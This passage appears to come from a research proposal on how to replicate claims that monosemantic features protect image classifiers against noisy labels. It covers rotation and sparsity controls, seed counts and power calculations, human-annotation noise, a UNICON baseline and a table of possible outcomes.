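- *A rotated copy* of the NCL features has the same geometry but mixed concepts. To make one, fill a square matrix with random numbers, make its columns perpendicular and of length 1, and multiply every feature vector by it.
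- *A PCA-reduced copy* of the ordinary features gives the classifier fewer inputs. The validation labels determine how many directions to keep.
- *A random sparse code* has as many zeros as the SAE code but no learned concepts. To make one, multiply the ordinary features by a random matrix and keep the 256 largest of the 2,048 results for each photograph.

With an L2 penalty and ordinary gradient descent, the rotated copy must give the same accuracy as the original, so comparing the two tests the code. A clear difference would suggest that some setting, such as Adam, treats the dimensions separately.

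The informative comparison uses an L1 penalty, under which the alignment of concepts with dimensions can affect performance. If this alignment helps with the task, the NCL features should do better than their rotated copy.

The replication should also score the random sparse code for monosemanticity. If it scores as high as the SAE code, either the measure mostly reflects sparsity or the SAE has learned little.

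### Varying monosemanticity by degrees

A comparison of two networks can't show whether more monosemanticity brings more robustness. The variants that Cui and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100 provide a ready-made series. The selector is the network that switches dimensions off in BayesNCL:

| | Semantic consistency (%) | Accuracy on clean labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 68.3 |
| NCL | 14.9 | 69.6 |
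| BayesNCL, three-layer selector | 26.4 | 68.1 |
| BayesNCL, standard | 36.1 | 70.4 |
| BayesNCL, one-layer selector | 40.9 | 69.6 |

If monosemanticity protects against wrong labels, accuracy at 90% noise should increase from the top of the table to the bottom, even though accuracy on clean labels doesn't. But these networks probably also differ in sparsity. With 100 equally common classes, each class makes up 1% of images, so a dimension that scores 40.9% can be active on at most 1%/0.409 = 2.4% of images. Each network should therefore be compared with a random sparse code that has the same number of active units.

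They may also differ in overall quality. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) had this problem in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, where they trained image networks with three strengths of a penalty that makes neighbouring neurons similar. The strongest penalty made the networks' SAE codes sparser but also lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Across their nine networks, accuracy alone explained 72% of the variation in sparsity, so they couldn't confidently attribute the sparser codes to the penalty.

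Partial rotation avoids both problems and needs no new networks. The dimensions of an NCL network are grouped into random pairs, and each pair is rotated by the same angle. A dog represented as (1, 0) moves to (0.97, 0.26) at 15 degrees and to (0.71, 0.71) at 45 degrees. The information and geometry stay the same while the dimensions become steadily more mixed. With an L1 penalty, a steady fall in accuracy as the angle grows would be strong evidence that alignment helps.

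### Separating the parts of NCE

Fine-tuning needs its own experiment, because training can change the geometry. In Wang and Zhang's only fine-tuning test, on CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, dropping directions didn't help the way it had with frozen features. For NCE, the replicator should train four versions, with and without the ReLU, each with and without non-negative classifier weights. All four should start from the same ordinary pretrained network and include the same projector, with weight decay and stopping time tuned for each. If non-negative weights produce the gain without the ReLU, the ReLU isn't responsible for it.

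### New seeds for pretraining

Repeating only the classifier's training leaves out most of what could vary, because every run uses the same pretrained network. Supporting a claim about NCL as a method requires several NCL networks. NCL pretraining took Cui and colleagues 194 minutes on ImageNet-100 and 71 minutes on CIFAR-100. At that speed, pretraining ten ordinary and ten NCL networks on ImageNet-100 would be feasible, taking about 65 hours.

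The analysis must then treat each network as one observation. In their main experiment, Ranka and colleagues measured how strongly small groups of neurons influence the network's output, for 20 classes in each of three networks per penalty strength. The effect of the strongest penalty had a p-value below 0.0001 when they treated the 60 results as independent, but 0.082 when they compared the three network averages. The 20 classes within a network share one training run, so measuring all of them provides little information about what another run would produce.

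### Test items and seeds for a 2-point gain

Suppose a method raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the gain must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. If each method has its own test set of *n* items, this requires

*n* = 2.8² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08)/0.02² ≈ 3,200

Testing both methods on the same items usually needs fewer, because only the items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If these make up a share *d* of the test set, then

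*n* ≈ 2.8² × *d*/0.02² = 19,600 *d*

If the new method alone is right on 4% of items and the old one alone on 2%, *d* is 6% and about 1,200 items are enough. If the shares are 6% and 4%, about 2,000 items are needed. The 5,000 validation photographs of ImageNet-100 are enough in either case, but the 872 sentences used to test MonoLoRA are too few. Preference tuning needs much larger tests than it has had. With 100 separate prompts per method and pass rates near 50%, a test could detect only a gain of about 20 points this reliably.

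More test items don't reduce the variation between training runs. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of *s* points, detecting a 2-point gain takes roughly 2 × 2.8² × (*s*/2)² = 3.9*s*² networks of each kind, plus one or two because *s* is itself an estimate. Ranka and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points on ImageNet-100, so three networks of each kind would be enough there. A standard deviation of 2 points would require about 17, and the 3.6 points reported for language models on the COPA reasoning test would require about 52.

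### Human labelling errors

Symmetric noise is unrealistic because every photograph is equally likely to be mislabelled, and every wrong class is equally likely to be chosen. People mostly mislabel photographs that are hard to recognise, and they confuse classes that look alike. Suppose annotators label 60% of distant wolves "dog". The classifier that best fits these labels classifies distant wolves as dogs, and more data labelled this way would only make it more confident. But under symmetric noise, the correct label stays the most common one for every kind of photograph, so the errors average out.

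Monosemantic features could even do harm when the label errors are human. A dimension that responds to distant, dog-like animals would make the annotators' mistake easier to learn. A result for symmetric noise therefore doesn't show whether these features help or hurt with human errors, which has to be tested separately.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues had online workers relabel the CIFAR training photographs, which makes it possible to test on real human errors. About 40% of the labels in the resulting CIFAR-100N are wrong, and the versions of CIFAR-10N range from 9% to 40%. Some photographs collected from the web have no correct label because they belong to none of the classes. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with random ones at matched rates. The web errors did less damage, but methods designed for noisy labels also improved on ordinary training by less. Networks also didn't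 always learn the correct patterns before fitting the web errors, so early stopping is less dependable there.

A replicator could train on CIFAR-100 with three sets of labels, each 40% wrong: one with symmetric errors, one with random errors that follow the rates at which human annotators confuse classes, and one with the annotators' actual labels. If a gain disappears with the second set, it depends on errors being spread evenly over the classes. If it disappears only with the third, it depends on errors being unrelated to the individual photograph. Tuning requires clean validation labels here, because noisy ones would favor classifiers that repeat the annotators' mistakes.

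Any gain is likely to be small at this noise rate. In the earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, NCL led by only 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise (52.6% against 51.2%). By the formula for shared test items, detecting a 1.4-point difference requires 2.8² × *d*/0.014² = 40,000 *d* photographs, where *d* is the fraction that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. The test set has 10,000 photographs, which is enough only if *d* is at most 0.25.

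### A noisy-label method as a yardstick

People with badly labelled data want to know whether monosemantic features help more than existing remedies. Many of these remedies treat the photographs with the lowest loss as correctly labelled and discard or relabel the rest. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) explains that this selects too many photographs from easy classes. UNICON, a method for extreme label noise, instead selects evenly across classes and also uses contrastive learning. It is a suitable baseline because the largest gains from monosemantic features also came at extreme noise rates. It should start from the same ordinary pretrained network and use no additional clean labels.

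Such methods can help simple classifiers too. In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), treating noisy examples as unlabelled raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on a network's intermediate layers from 83.2% to 85.2% on unfamiliar kinds of data. Applying such a method to NCL networks as well would show whether its gain adds to NCL's.

### Possible outcomes

| Result | What it would imply |
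|---|---|
| The unchanged code doesn't reproduce the gap | The original gain depended on an unreported setting or on chance |
| The gap closes when every classifier is tuned | The classifier on ordinary features was badly regularised |
| The gap survives tuning, but the PCA-reduced copy closes it | Having fewer directions to overfit explains the gain |
| The gap survives tuning, but the random sparse code closes it | Sparsity is enough, and learned concepts are unnecessary |
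| NCL beats all these controls, but its rotated copy does equally well even with an L1 penalty | NCL produces better geometry, and alignment with concepts adds nothing |
| With an L1 penalty, accuracy falls steadily as the rotation angle grows | Alignment with concepts helps classifiers that can exploit it |
| Only the NCE versions with non-negative weights improve | The restriction on the classifier explains the fine-tuning gain |
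| The gain appears with symmetric noise but not with human labels | The features resist random errors, not the mistakes people make |
| The gain is real, but UNICON on the ordinary network does better | Monosemanticity has an effect, but is not the best remedy for wrong labels |
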